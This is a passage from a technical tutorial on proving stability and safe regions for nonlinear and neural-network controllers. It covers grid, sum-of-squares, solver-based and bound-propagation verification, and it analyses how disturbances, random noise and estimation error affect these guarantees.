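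Garone and Nicotra therefore move the goal gradually, and more slowly as v approaches c. Takayama and colleagues use the same formula in a system that combines a battery with a supercapacitor, and freeze the goal when the energy reaches the threshold. A digital controller changes the goal in steps. *Discrete-Time Implementation of Explicit Reference Governor* (2024) shows that after a step the old level set may no longer fit inside the constraints, so the controller has to check the new energy against the new threshold before it applies the change.

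## Proving that the energy falls everywhere in the region

A threshold is only as reliable as the proof that the energy falls throughout V(c). For the balancing pendulum, we could prove this with a short calculation by hand, but most nonlinear systems and nearly all neural networks require a computer. Several methods can produce the proof if the designer knows the dynamics exactly.

### Why testing many states is not a proof

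Testing can check only finitely many of the infinitely many states in V(c). If the energy rises on one ten-millionth of the region's volume, a million states picked at random will all miss that part about 90 per cent of the time. A million successful random tests do give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about three in a million random states fail. But a learning controller does not visit states at random, and it may repeatedly visit the few that fail.

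Simulating whole trajectories has the same weakness. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a neural controller and a neural energy function for a simulated quadrotor with 12 states. They simulated over a million trajectories from inside the region, and all of them converged to the goal. Yet a longer search, which followed the gradient towards worse states, often still found states where the energy rose. Those states may be harmless, but the invariance theorem does not cover a region that contains them.

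*SCORE* (2026) extends the statistical approach. It searches for the worst states with noisy gradient steps, then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to estimate how bad the worst state could be. It handled a system with 500 state variables, but the result is still a statement of confidence. The test was also easy, since the system was linear and stable, so solving the Lyapunov equation would have given a proof.

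### Grid points with a margin

Testing a finite set of states can prove that the energy falls between them too, if the designer knows how fast the energy change can vary from state to state. Let F(x) be the next state and Δ(x) = v(F(x)) − v(x) the energy change in one step. Suppose L is a Lipschitz constant of Δ and every state lies within a distance d of some grid point. Then Δ at any state is at most Ld above its value at the nearest grid point, so if Δ is below −Ld at a grid point, the energy falls at every state within d of it. Berkenkamp and colleagues use this kind of check, with an extra allowance for uncertainty in the model.

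Take F(x) = 0.8x and v(x) = x² on the interval from −1 to 1. One step reduces the energy from x² to 0.64x², so Δ(x) = −0.36x², and the energy falls everywhere except at 0. Moving x by a small distance changes v(x) by at most 2 times that distance. It changes F(x) by 0.8 times the distance, and hence v(F(x)) by at most 1.6 times the distance. Adding these two Lipschitz constants, 2 and 1.6, gives a generic bound of L = 3.6.

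If the grid points are 0.02 apart, every state is within d = 0.01 of one. The margin is then 0.036, and a grid point passes only if 0.36x² > 0.036, or |x| > 0.316. The check therefore leaves almost a third of the interval unproved. Halving the spacing to 0.01 lowers the limit on |x| only to 0.224, because the limit is √(10d). Lowering it to 0.01 would take 100,000 grid points.

A tighter Lipschitz constant helps more than a finer grid. The slope of Δ never exceeds 0.72, a fifth of the generic bound. Using that value on the original grid lowers the limit from 0.316 to 0.141. Using a separate constant around each grid point lowers the limit further, to about 0.03, because Δ is almost flat near the goal.

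*Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) divides the domain into regions with sampled states at their corners and uses a Lipschitz bound for each region, because the number of evenly spaced samples tends to be huge. Whenever a proof from an even grid exists, a regional proof exists too. *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems* (2016) also works region by region, using boxes, and allows dynamics that jump from one formula to another.

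The number of state variables is a greater obstacle than the constant. In a cube that extends from −1 to 1 in each of n directions, keeping every state within 0.01 of a grid point takes about 100ⁿ × n^{n/2} points. The factor n^{n/2} arises because, for a fixed cell width, the distance from a cell's centre to its corners grows with n. The grid needs 20,000 points for two variables, 1.6 billion for four, and about 4 × 10¹⁹ for eight. A computer checking a billion points per second would finish the four-variable grid in under two seconds and the eight-variable grid in about 1,300 years.

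### Sum-of-squares proofs

Algebra can settle every state at once. In a blog post with worked code, Wei-Chen Li (2025), in *Finding Lyapunov function and region of attraction using convex optimization*, gives the example

dx/dt = −x − 2y²,  dy/dt = −y − xy − 2y³.

A solver returns the energy function v = 0.5x² + y². Differentiating it and collecting terms gives

−dv/dt = (x + 2y²)² + 2y².

The right-hand side is a sum of squares that is zero only at the origin, so the energy falls at every other state in the plane. Anyone can check the proof by multiplying out the brackets.

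To find such squares, the computer writes −dv/dt as z(x)ᵀQz(x), as in the search for a polynomial v. As *Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification on Manifolds with Applications in Spacecraft Attitude Control* (2026) explains, the polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀQz is never negative, whatever values the entries of z take. Matching coefficients gives linear equations for the entries of Q, and a semidefinite programming solver looks for a positive semidefinite Q that satisfies them.

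Most systems do not lose energy everywhere, so the designer has to confine the inequality to V(c). Consider dx/dt = −x + x³ with v = x². Here −dv/dt = 2x² − 2x⁴, which is negative beyond |x| = 1 and so cannot be a sum of squares. The remedy is a multiplier λ(x), which is itself a sum of squares. The designer requires

−dv/dt − λ(x)(c − v(x))

to be a sum of squares. Inside V(c), c − v is not negative, so −dv/dt is at least λ(c − v), which is at least zero. Outside V(c), the multiplier term is positive and can make up for rising energy. For c = 0.9, the multiplier λ = 2x² leaves 0.2x², which is a square. The energy therefore falls throughout V(0.9) except at the goal.

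If the designer also wants the solver to find c, the product of c and the unknown multiplier makes the search non-convex. Li's way round this is to attach the multiplier to dv/dt and require

‖x‖²(v(x) − c) − λ(x) dv/dt

to be a sum of squares. In the example, λ = 0.5 leaves (1 − c)x², so a single convex search finds the exact limit, c = 1. The energy falls wherever v is strictly below that limit, while x = 1 is a resting state. *Global stability of vehicle-with-driver dynamics via Sum-of-Squares programming* (2025) explains the factor ‖x‖². At the goal, dv/dt is zero and v − c is negative, so without the factor no multiplier could satisfy the condition.

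Li also claims that λ need not be a sum of squares. Without that requirement, the condition proves only that dv/dt is never zero inside the region, except at the goal. Near the goal dv/dt is negative, and by continuity it stays negative at every state connected to the goal by a path inside the region. The argument therefore works only if V(c) is in one piece, which Li does not mention. V(c) is always in one piece for quadratic energy functions, but may not be for other polynomials.

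A failed search does not prove that the energy rises, because some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. The best-known example is Motzkin's polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1. The restriction to polynomials also rules out some sensors. Yang and colleagues point out that the method cannot handle their quadrotor's lidar, whose readings stop at a maximum distance. When a polynomial replaces a sine, the proof must also bound the approximation error.

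The method requires so much computation that it is limited to small systems unless the designer accepts a restricted search. *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization* (2017) allows only certain simple forms of Q, which can be searched by solvers that need less computation. On one family of test problems, it handled almost twice as many states as the full method. It also produced a balancing controller and a quadratic energy function for a model of a humanoid robot with 30 states and 14 inputs. *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (2019) judged that standard sum-of-squares solvers could not handle a problem of that size at the time. The restricted search is less accurate, so it may find a smaller region than the full method would.

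*Sparse sum-of-squares (SOS) optimization* (2018) instead takes advantage of systems in which each state interacts with only a few others. It found quadratic energy functions for randomly generated cubic systems with up to 50 states, each linked only to its neighbours in a chain. At 50 states, the restricted searches took nearly five minutes, and the sparse method was about 200 times faster. The proofs covered only a small box, from −0.1 to 0.1 in each direction.

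### Solvers for logical and mixed-integer constraints

For a neural network, the designer can use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines logical reasoning with arithmetic, to check for counterexamples. Given the statement "x is in the region, away from the goal, and dv/dt is at least zero", the solver either proves that no state satisfies it or returns a candidate. dReal, the solver most used for this purpose, works with a small numerical tolerance, so a state it returns may only come close to being a counterexample, but its proofs that none exists are sound. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses an SMT solver to verify an energy function made of a quadratic and a neural network.

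Mixed-integer programming suits networks built from ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The solver gives each neuron a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Once those variables are fixed, the network is linear. Forty neurons have about a trillion on-off patterns, although the solver can rule out many at once. The dynamics must also be piecewise linear, so for most machines the designer has to approximate them.

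Both kinds of solver have handled neural energy functions only for systems with few states. According to Yang and colleagues, earlier work with SMT solvers struggled beyond two states, and Wu and colleagues handled a cart and pole, which has four. Wu and colleagues also reported a result for an aircraft with six states, but Yang and colleagues found that the code had skipped parts of the box, and training failed after they corrected it. In the tests in *SCORE*, combinations of neural networks and SMT solvers ran out of time beyond two states.

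### Bounding the energy change box by box

A lower bound on the energy's fall is enough if it is positive, so the designer doesn't need the exact value. α,β-CROWN, a program first developed to verify neural networks, computes such bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on using the program in control, describes how it works.

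The program breaks the whole expression, including the controller, the dynamics and the energy function, into elementary steps such as additions, multiplications and sines. On a given box of states, it bounds each step above and below by linear functions. For a ReLU neuron with an input z between −1 and 3, the upper line is 0.75(z + 1), and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works as the lower line. The program then works backwards from the output, combining these lines into one linear lower bound for the whole expression. Because this bound is linear, its minimum over the box is at a corner and is easy to find.

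For F(x) = 0.8x and v = x², the program has to show that x² − 0.64x² is positive. Suppose it bounds the two terms separately and does not simplify them first. On the box from 0.5 to 1, x² is at least 0.25 and 0.64x² is at most 0.64, so simple interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.39, which proves nothing. Linear bounds do much better. On this box, x² lies above its tangent 1.5x − 0.5625 and below its chord 1.5x − 0.5. The difference is therefore at least

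1.5x − 0.5625 − 0.64(1.5x − 0.5) = 0.54x − 0.2425,

which is at least 0.0275. The linear bounds succeed because they keep track of the fact that both terms depend on the same x.

On the larger box from 0 to 1, the same method gives −0.25, so the program splits the box in half and tests each half, a procedure called branch-and-bound. The half from 0.5 to 1 passes, and the program splits the half from 0 to 0.5 again. Ten rounds prove that the energy falls for every x from 0.001 to 1 using ten boxes, and another ten cover the negative side. An even grid with the generic Lipschitz constant would need ten million points to get as close to the goal.

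The program first uses gradient steps to search for a counterexample, since one state where the energy does not fall ends the attempt. It then splits the region into boxes. When the system has several state variables, it usually splits a box along the side where the linear bound varies most. A graphics processor can check tens of thousands of boxes at once. If time runs out, the outcome is unknown.

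In continuous time, the program must also bound the gradient of v and multiply it by the velocity. Li and colleagues found in their two-stage work that these products loosen the bounds and make larger systems hard to verify. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) obtains tighter bounds by also limiting the second and third derivatives of the network. This makes verification much faster, but the computation required still grows rapidly with the number of states.

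### From a box to V(c)

α,β-CROWN works on boxes, and V(c) is hardly ever a box. Requiring the energy to fall throughout a surrounding box may ask for too much. For example, let F(x) = 0.5x + x³ and v = x². The energy falls only when |x| is below about 0.707. V(0.49), which extends from −0.7 to 0.7, is a valid safe region, but a check of the whole box from −1 to 1 fails, since the state 1 moves to 1.5.

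In their tutorial, Li and colleagues therefore use the either-or condition from Yang and colleagues' direct test. Every state x in the box must meet it:

v(x) ≥ c, or [v(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)v(x) and F(x) is in the box].

The constant κ is the fraction of its energy that the system must lose at each step. In the example, κ can be 0.01. The part of the box from 0.75 to 1 passes immediately because v is at least 0.5625 there, even though the energy rises. The part from 0 to 0.5 passes only if the energy falls by the required fraction.

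The program checks two either-or statements, one about the fall in energy and one about the next state. A small box passes each check once the bounds show that one of the alternatives holds throughout that box. If v is positive away from the goal and both statements hold at every state in the full box, the states in the full box with v below c form a forward invariant set, and all of them converge to the goal.

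In continuous time a state cannot jump out of the box, but it can flow out through a side if V(c) extends past that side. The designer therefore checks that the velocity does not point outwards wherever V(c) meets a side of the box. With n states, the box has 2n sides, and only one component of the velocity matters on each. For example, dx₁/dt must not be positive on the side where x₁ = 1. If V(c) lies entirely inside the box, no check is needed. Li and colleagues give one version of the resulting theorem in the tutorial and another in the two-stage paper. They state both for all of V(c), but the proof covers only the part inside the box.

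### The hole around the goal

At the goal, the energy and its rate of change are both zero, so any slack in a bound makes the proof fail. In the example with F(x) = 0.8x, the box containing 0 fails however often the program splits it. A neural energy function causes another difficulty if its value at the goal is not exactly zero, as in Li and colleagues' two-stage method. Verifiers therefore usually leave out a small neighbourhood of the goal.

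The shape of the excluded region affects what the proof guarantees. Li and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues left out a small box. A proof that excludes a box does not show that the energy falls inside it, so a trajectory could gain energy there, leave, lose the energy and come back, without ever settling.

Li and colleagues instead leave out a smaller sublevel set, V(c₁), and verify that the energy falls in the band between c₁ and a larger threshold c₂. In continuous time, the energy then falls everywhere on the boundary of V(c₁), so a state that enters V(c₁) cannot leave it. If the energy v also falls at a rate of at least κv in the band, every trajectory from V(c₂) reaches V(c₁) within ln(c₂/c₁)/κ. With κ = 0.1 per second and c₂ = 100c₁, that is 46 seconds.

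The designer can then claim that every trajectory ends up and stays near the goal. This is weaker than convergence, because the state might circle the goal forever or come to rest beside it inside V(c₁). It may be good enough for a drone that has to hover within a few centimetres of a point.

In discrete time, a state in the hole could jump across the band, so the designer also has to show that states in the hole stay there. A numerical tolerance can create such a hole. An introductory example in the tutorial requires v(F(x)) − 0.9v(x) to be below 10⁻⁶. This guarantees that the energy falls where v is at least 10⁻⁵, but allows it to rise closer to the goal. If v is below 10⁻⁵, the next energy is below 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁵, so the state stays in the hole, provided that the next state is still in the box.

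The designer can often cover the hole with a separate proof that uses the quadratic energy from the Lyapunov equation. This energy falls throughout some small ellipse around the goal. If V(c₁) fits inside that ellipse, every trajectory that reaches V(c₁) then converges to the goal.

### Training with the proof in mind

A newly trained neural energy function rarely passes verification. In counterexample-guided training, the designer searches for states that violate the decrease condition, adds them to the training data, retrains the controller and the energy function, and repeats until the search finds none. Early versions used an SMT or mixed-integer solver for each search. Yang and colleagues replaced the solver with fast gradient steps from many starting states and ran the verifier only after training.

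This works best on a controller that already nearly succeeds. Li and colleagues add an earlier stage in which they train v to resemble Zubov's function. They pick training states from inside and outside the current estimate of the region, and enlarge the training box to contain every simulated trajectory that converges.

They then tested each part alone on a cart and pole. With only counterexample training, no run passed even the simulation tests. With only the Zubov stage, every run passed the simulations but none passed formal verification. With both stages, every run passed formal verification. Replacing their method of choosing training states with random sampling brought the success rate back to zero. In this test, then, counterexample training worked only when it had a good energy function to repair.

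Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, identify a further weakness in training on individual states. It can remove every counterexample that a search finds and still leave the verifier's bounds so loose that the proof takes hours. Their method, certified training, divides the domain into small boxes, computes an upper bound on the violation in each, and adjusts the networks to push those bounds down to zero. Ordinary gradient training can make these adjustments because the bounds vary smoothly enough with the networks' weights.

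After each pass over the data, the method splits the boxes that still fail. For a quadrotor with six states, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million. In every system tested, at least 94 per cent of the boxes had passed by the end of training. The verifier then starts from these boxes, so it need not find a good subdivision again. The training also needs a penalty that keeps the region large, because an energy function that is above c almost everywhere meets the either-or condition without certifying a useful region.

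### Region sizes, times and the largest systems

Shi and colleagues compared their method with that of Yang and colleagues on discrete-time systems. The table gives the verification time and the area or volume of the certified region. The areas and volumes are comparable only within a row.

| System | States | Yang and colleagues: time | Region | Shi and colleagues: time | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
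| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 239 | 1.8 s | 505 |
| Pendulum, weaker motor | 2 | 25 s | 187 | 2.2 s | 458 |
| Path tracking, loose steering limit | 2 | 39 s | 18.3 | 3.0 s | 20.8 |
| Path tracking, tight steering limit | 2 | 34 s | 10.5 | 3.6 s | 14.0 |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 94 s | 6.3 | 5.3 s | 12.2 |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 3.3 | 49 s | 54.4 |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

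Certified training gave a larger region and a faster proof in every row. The volumes exaggerate the gain, though. The lidar quadrotor's region has 164 times the volume, but in eight dimensions that corresponds to being only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. Four of the eight dimensions are the quadrotor's states, and the other four are the errors in the controller's estimates of those states.

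As the last row shows, the verifier examined 12 boxes for the pendulum with a strong motor and 2.7 billion for the lidar quadrotor. It did not finish verifying the lidar quadrotor within 12 hours when it started without the boxes left over from training.

Continuous-time systems are harder to verify. For systems with two states, Li and colleagues verified each energy function in about four seconds with α,β-CROWN. dReal took about two minutes for the easiest system and almost 11 hours for the Van der Pol oscillator. They describe the speed-up as 40 to 10,000 times, although their reported times for path tracking with the looser limit show a speed-up of only 30 times. For the cart and pole, which has four states, α,β-CROWN took 21 hours and dReal returned no answer.

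For a quadrotor with six states, Li and colleagues verified only a thin band of energies, from 0.2 to 0.20001, and the verification took 58 hours. This result proves that a state in V(0.2) stays there, but not that it converges. For the quadrotor with 12 states, they had only simulations.

Their certified regions were much larger than those of the discrete-time methods. On the cart and pole, the average volume was 306, against 0.93 for the only run of Shi and colleagues' method that succeeded in the comparison. But Shi and colleagues worked in a fixed box from −1 to 1 in each of four dimensions, so their region's volume could not exceed 16. Much of the gain comes from letting the box grow during training.

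The lidar quadrotor, with eight states, is the largest of these systems with a formally verified neural controller that provably converges to its goal. Quadratic energy functions have worked for larger systems, namely the humanoid with 30 states and the sparse chain with 50. A quadratic in 50 states has at most 1,275 coefficients, and the chain's dynamics link each state to no more than two others.

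## Disturbances, random noise and measurement error

The guarantees so far assume that the model gives the next state exactly and that the controller knows the current one. On a real machine, wind, uneven friction and noisy sensors violate both assumptions. The guarantees fail first near the goal, where the energy is almost zero and falls so slowly that even a small disturbance can make it rise. A region that is too small is therefore also unsafe, so the threshold c has a lower limit as well as the upper limits set by the constraints and the decrease condition.

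### A push of limited size

Suppose the wind pushes the balancing pendulum with an unknown torque w, which may change at any moment but is never larger than d. The energy v = 1.25θ² + 0.5θω + 0.375ω² has slope 0.5θ + 0.75ω in the direction of ω, so the push adds (0.5θ + 0.75ω)w to dv/dt. Together with the earlier bound on the sine term, this gives

dv/dt ≤ −(1 − 0.150θ²)‖x‖² + 0.901d‖x‖.

The first term shrinks with the square of the distance from the goal and the second only in proportion to the distance, so the effect of the push can exceed the first term near the goal. Inside V(0.170) the angle is at most 0.396, which keeps the bracket above 0.976. The energy therefore falls wherever ‖x‖ is greater than 0.923d.

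To turn that distance into a threshold, the designer needs the highest energy within it. The largest eigenvalue of P is 1.316, so the quadratic part xᵀPx is at most 1.316 at distance 1 from the goal. The energy within 0.923d of the goal is therefore at most 1.316 × (0.923d)², or about 1.12d². If c is higher than this, the energy falls everywhere on the boundary of V(c), regardless of the wind.

For d = 0.1, the lower limit is 0.011. Every V(c) with c between 0.011 and 0.170 is robustly forward invariant, meaning no trajectory leaves it under any disturbance within the bound. The bound on dv/dt also shows that the energy of a pendulum starting anywhere in V(0.170) is below 0.02 within six seconds and then stays below it.

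The pendulum may not converge to the goal. Under a steady push of 0.1, it comes to rest leaning by about 0.05 radians, with an energy of 0.003. Under a changing push, it may never come to rest. A separate proof can often cover the region around the goal that a verifier leaves out, but it can't here because the energy actually rises in that region.

Doubling the disturbance quadruples the lower limit. Once d exceeds about 0.39, the lower limit passes 0.170, and this bound certifies no threshold that respects the motor's torque limit. The pendulum may still be safe at larger d. Summing the lingering effects of the worst possible sequence of pushes shows that a pendulum starting upright at rest stays within its angle, speed and torque limits for d up to about 0.8. The energy bound is more cautious because it covers every state on the boundary of the ellipse, most of which a pendulum pushed from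 upright cannot reach.

Takayama and colleagues give the general formula for quadratic energy functions. They find the distance at which the guaranteed decrease equals the largest effect of the disturbance, then multiply the square of that distance by the largest eigenvalue of P.

Their claim that every trajectory enters the resulting inner set in finite time is not quite true. For example, for dx/dt = −x + w with |w| at most 1 and v = x², the formula gives a lower limit of 1, but with w = 1 a state that starts at 2 approaches 1 without ever reaching it. The claim holds for any slightly larger inner set.

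### Energy lost and added at each step

For a controller that acts at fixed intervals, Li and colleagues give a condition in their tutorial that a verifier can check. Whatever the disturbance, the next energy must satisfy

v(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)v(x) + ν,

where κ is the fraction of its energy that the system loses in a step and ν is the most that a disturbance can add. The next state must also stay in the verified box. The lower limit on c follows in one line. A state in V(c) has an energy of at most c, so the next energy is at most (1 − κ)c + ν. This is at most c exactly when ν ≤ κc, or

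c ≥ ν/κ.

At a lower threshold, the energy lost from a state on the boundary may not make up for what the disturbance adds. Applying the condition over and over gives

v(x_t) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗ v(x₀) + (1 − (1 − κ)ᵗ)ν/κ,

so the upper bound on the energy tends to ν/κ, wherever in the region the state started.

For the linearised pendulum with d = 0.1 and updates every 0.05 seconds, κ = 0.017 and ν = 0.00017 satisfy the condition. They give a lower limit of 0.010, close to the 0.011 from the continuous-time calculation. Without a disturbance, the energy falls by at least 3.4 per cent per step. A push adds more energy when the pendulum is already moving fast in the same direction, so the designer sets κ to about half of 3.4 per cent to let a single, small ν cover the fast states too. Choosing κ = 0.030 instead would require a ν of about 0.00052 and raise the lower limit to 0.017.

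Testing invariance directly avoids the fixed ν. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) do this in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, using a verifier to show that v(next state) is at most c for every state in V(c) and every permitted disturbance. They impose a separate condition on how strongly disturbances affect the system's performance. For comparison, they derive a method based on matrix inequalities, which requires (1 − s)c to be at least a constant times the square of the disturbance bound. This is the same rule as before, c ≥ ν/κ, with κ = 1 − s.

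In reported tests, the direct method certified regions up to 78 times as large as the matrix method did. The direct invariance test explains only part of this gain, because the matrix method also had to replace the known nonlinear dynamics with cautious bounds. A drawback of the direct test is that the verifier must search over disturbances as well as states, and each component of the disturbance adds a dimension.

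Some disturbances are large but rare. If they add a total of at most S to the energy over all time, and the energy otherwise never rises, the designer doesn't need κ. A state that starts with an energy of at most c − S stays in V(c), because the disturbances can't raise its energy above c.

### When noise has no largest value

Engineers often model noise with a normal distribution, which puts no limit on the noise's size, so no bounded region is certain to be invariant. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, point out that a system with unbounded noise will leave any bounded set with probability 1 if it runs forever, because a single disturbance large enough to push it out will eventually occur.

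The risk of leaving the region accumulates over time. If the chance of leaving is at least p in every step, from every state in the region, the chance of staying inside for N steps is at most (1 − p)^N. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) generalises this kind of bound, using a function whose expected value must grow instead of shrink. Such a bound can show that a design is too risky, but showing that it is safe requires an upper bound on the chance of leaving.

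The energy function supplies one if the expected energy never rises. Suppose that at every state in V(c), the average of v over all possible next states is at most v(x). Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a supermartingale. To bound the chance of leaving, stop the clock at the moment when the state first leaves V(c), or after N steps if it is still inside. The expected energy at that moment is at most v(x₀), since it did not rise in any step before it. In the runs that left, the energy is above c, and in the others it is at least zero. Therefore

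c × P(leaves within N steps) ≤ v(x₀).

Dividing by c gives a bound of v(x₀)/c, which does not depend on N and so also holds for a run of unlimited length. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which Cosner and colleagues use in their proofs.

A balancing pendulum at rest at 0.05 radians has an energy of 0.0031. If the region's energy limit is c = 0.170 and the expected energy never rises, the pendulum's chance of ever leaving the region is at most about 1.8 per cent. For a pendulum at rest at 0.3 radians, the same bound is 66 per cent. Both starts would be equally safe without noise, which makes the guarantee depend on how deep inside the region the pendulum starts.

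### Why the risk usually grows with time

The pendulum meets that condition only for certain kinds of noise. At the goal the energy is zero, so a random push can only raise it, and the average next energy is above zero. Noise added to the state therefore breaks the condition at the goal, even if the noise is bounded and very small. If the noise is unbounded, the system is also certain to leave eventually, so its chance of ever leaving cannot be below 1.8 per cent.

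The condition can hold if the noise shrinks near the goal. Suppose the next state is (0.8 + n)x, where n is random with mean zero and standard deviation s. A motor whose strength fluctuates might produce this kind of noise. If the energy is v = x², the expected next energy is (0.64 + s²)v, which is at most v for any s up to 0.6.

For added noise, the designer can allow the expected energy to rise by at most b per step. After N steps it is at most v(x₀) + bN, and the same argument gives

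P(leaves within N steps) ≤ (v(x₀) + bN)/c.

Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, give this bound together with sharper ones, which they trace to Harold Kushner's work on stochastic stability in the 1960s. If the energy also shrinks by a fraction κ on average, so that the expected next energy is at most (1 − κ)v(x) + b, and b/κ is at most c, then

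P(leaves within N steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − v(x₀)/c)(1 − b/c)^N.

The requirement b/κ ≤ c is the same as the lower limit for bounded disturbances, except that the average addition b replaces the largest addition ν. It ensures that the expected margin c − v after each step is at least 1 − b/c times its previous value. Runs that have left have a negative margin, so dropping them from the average can only raise it, and the average margin of the remaining runs then sets a minimum on how many there are. If b/κ is above c, Santoyo and colleagues use a different formula, whose bound eventually exceeds 100 per cent.

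If v is quadratic and the noise has mean zero, b is the average value of v at the noise vector. Suppose the linearised pendulum receives a random torque with a standard deviation of 0.1, drawn afresh every 0.05 seconds. The resulting change in speed per step has a standard deviation of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so b = 0.375 × 0.005², or about 0.0000094.

| Time, from rest at 0.05 radians | Bound without shrinking | Bound with shrinking |
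|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8.5% | 8.1% |
| 15 minutes | over 100% | 64% |

The real risk is negligible, because the long-run average energy is at most b/κ, about 0.00028 or one six-hundredth of the threshold, and normally distributed noise almost never pushes the energy that far above its average. The bounds use only the average energy, so they must also hold for noise that is zero for hours and then produces one very large disturbance. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) instead proposes Freedman's inequality, which accounts for how much the energy varies and how far it can jump in a single step.

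Many controllers leave out b because they predict the next state as if there were no noise and evaluate the energy there. For a quadratic v, this underestimates the expected next energy by exactly b. Cosner and colleagues correct for this error in a controller that otherwise follows the operator's commands as closely as possible, and test it on a simulated four-legged robot walking along a narrow path. They also bound the probability that the state leaves the safe set by more than a chosen amount, which is useful when a small violation does little harm.

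### Proving and monitoring the expected decrease

To use any of these bounds, the designer has to prove a condition on an average over all possible noise values. For polynomial dynamics and a polynomial v, Santoyo and colleagues calculate this average exactly. For example, the fourth power of zero-mean, normally distributed noise averages 3σ⁴, where σ is the standard deviation. The result is a polynomial in x, so sum-of-squares optimisation can handle it as before. The search for v is convex when the controller and κ are fixed, and they try different values of κ in turn.

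When v is a neural network, its average over the noise usually has no formula. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) studies systems in continuous time, where noise adds a term containing the second derivatives of v to the expected rate of change of v. It trains networks on computed bounds so that the required inequalities hold throughout the domain, but this method reaches its practical limit at around five state variables. A second method, which trains on sampled states, handled at least ten. Its guarantee is weaker because it allows a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

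A correct proof may still assume the wrong noise distribution. A single rise in energy is weak evidence of this, since noise also causes rises when the certificate is valid. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) therefore uses a monitor that places imaginary bets on the energy while the system runs. If the certificate is valid, the bets make no profit on average, and Ville's inequality limits the probability that the monitor's wealth ever becomes large. A monitor that starts with one unit and raises the alarm at 100 would have at most a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, however long it ran.

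### When the controller sees only an estimate

A controller rarely measures the whole state. It works from an estimate x̂, which sensors and a filter provide. Suppose the estimate is always within a distance δ of the true state x. The estimated energy may then be below c while the true energy is above it, so the designer has to lower the threshold for the estimate by the largest energy error that δ can cause. If L is a Lipschitz constant of v in and around the region, it is enough to require

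v(x̂) ≤ c − Lδ.

A quadratic v allows a sharper rule, because √v behaves like a distance. The value of √v at the true state x is at most its value at the estimate x̂ plus its value at the error x − x̂. For the balancing pendulum, √v at the error is at most 1.147δ, where 1.147 is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of P. With δ = 0.02 and c = 0.170, the estimated energy must be at most (0.412 − 0.023)², or about 0.151.

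This margin can only be used to check whether the pendulum is in the region now. Whether it stays there also depends on the controller, which acts on the estimated state rather than the true one. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) treats an error in the estimate as an error in the control action. The pendulum's controller applies −3θ̂ − 2ω̂, which differs from the intended torque by at most √(3² + 2²)δ = 3.61δ. This error has the same effect as a wind disturbance of that size. With d = 3.61δ, the lower limit of 1.12d² becomes about 14.6δ², or 0.006 for δ = 0.02. If the wind also pushes with up to 0.1, the two disturbances add up to at most 0.172 and the lower limit rises to 0.033.

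The upper limit also changes. The motor may have to supply 0.072 more torque than the true state requires, which lowers the threshold from 0.170 to 0.154. To guarantee that the true state is in V(0.154), the estimated energy must be at most 0.136.

A designer can also make the controller resist disturbances more strongly. Nanayakkara and colleagues do this by adding to the barrier condition a term that grows with the action's influence on h. Their controller keeps the original set invariant when the errors are small and a larger set invariant when they are moderate. The designer needs to know δ only to calculate which set stays invariant, not to build the controller.

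For the pendulum, the corresponding change is an extra torque of −k(0.5θ + 0.75ω), which is largest where the wind could add the most energy. With k = 1 and no estimation error, the lower limit on the threshold falls from 1.12d² to about 0.33d². The motor must also supply this extra torque, so its torque limit reduces the largest threshold from 0.170 to 0.099. Even so, the region tolerates wind up to d = 0.54 instead of 0.39.

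A stronger response also amplifies errors in the estimate. If estimation error is the only disturbance, the pendulum's lower limit is smallest at about k = 4, where the upper limit has dropped to 0.033, and rises at higher k. For the same reason, Nanayakkara and colleagues advise starting with a weak correction and increasing it gradually.

They tested their method on a simulated Segway whose safe set is an energy region, v = 3φ² + 2φω + ω² ≤ 1, where φ is the lean angle and ω its rate of change. They shifted each estimate towards the middle of the region, so the Segway appeared safer than it was. With errors of size 0.2 in the angle and speed together, the Segway left the region under the ordinary barrier condition but stayed inside under the strengthened one.

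In another simulation, a wheeled robot had to stay in a corridor while following a path that ran partly outside it. The ordinary condition failed at an error of only 0.1. A strong correction kept the robot safe at that error, but the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor and hardly followed the path.

Nanayakkara and colleagues prove that their correction is possible whenever the original barrier condition can be satisfied, but their proof assumes that actions can be arbitrarily large. A real motor has limited torque, so the designer has to check the torque limit again after every increase in the correction.

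## Learning the dynamics without leaving the region

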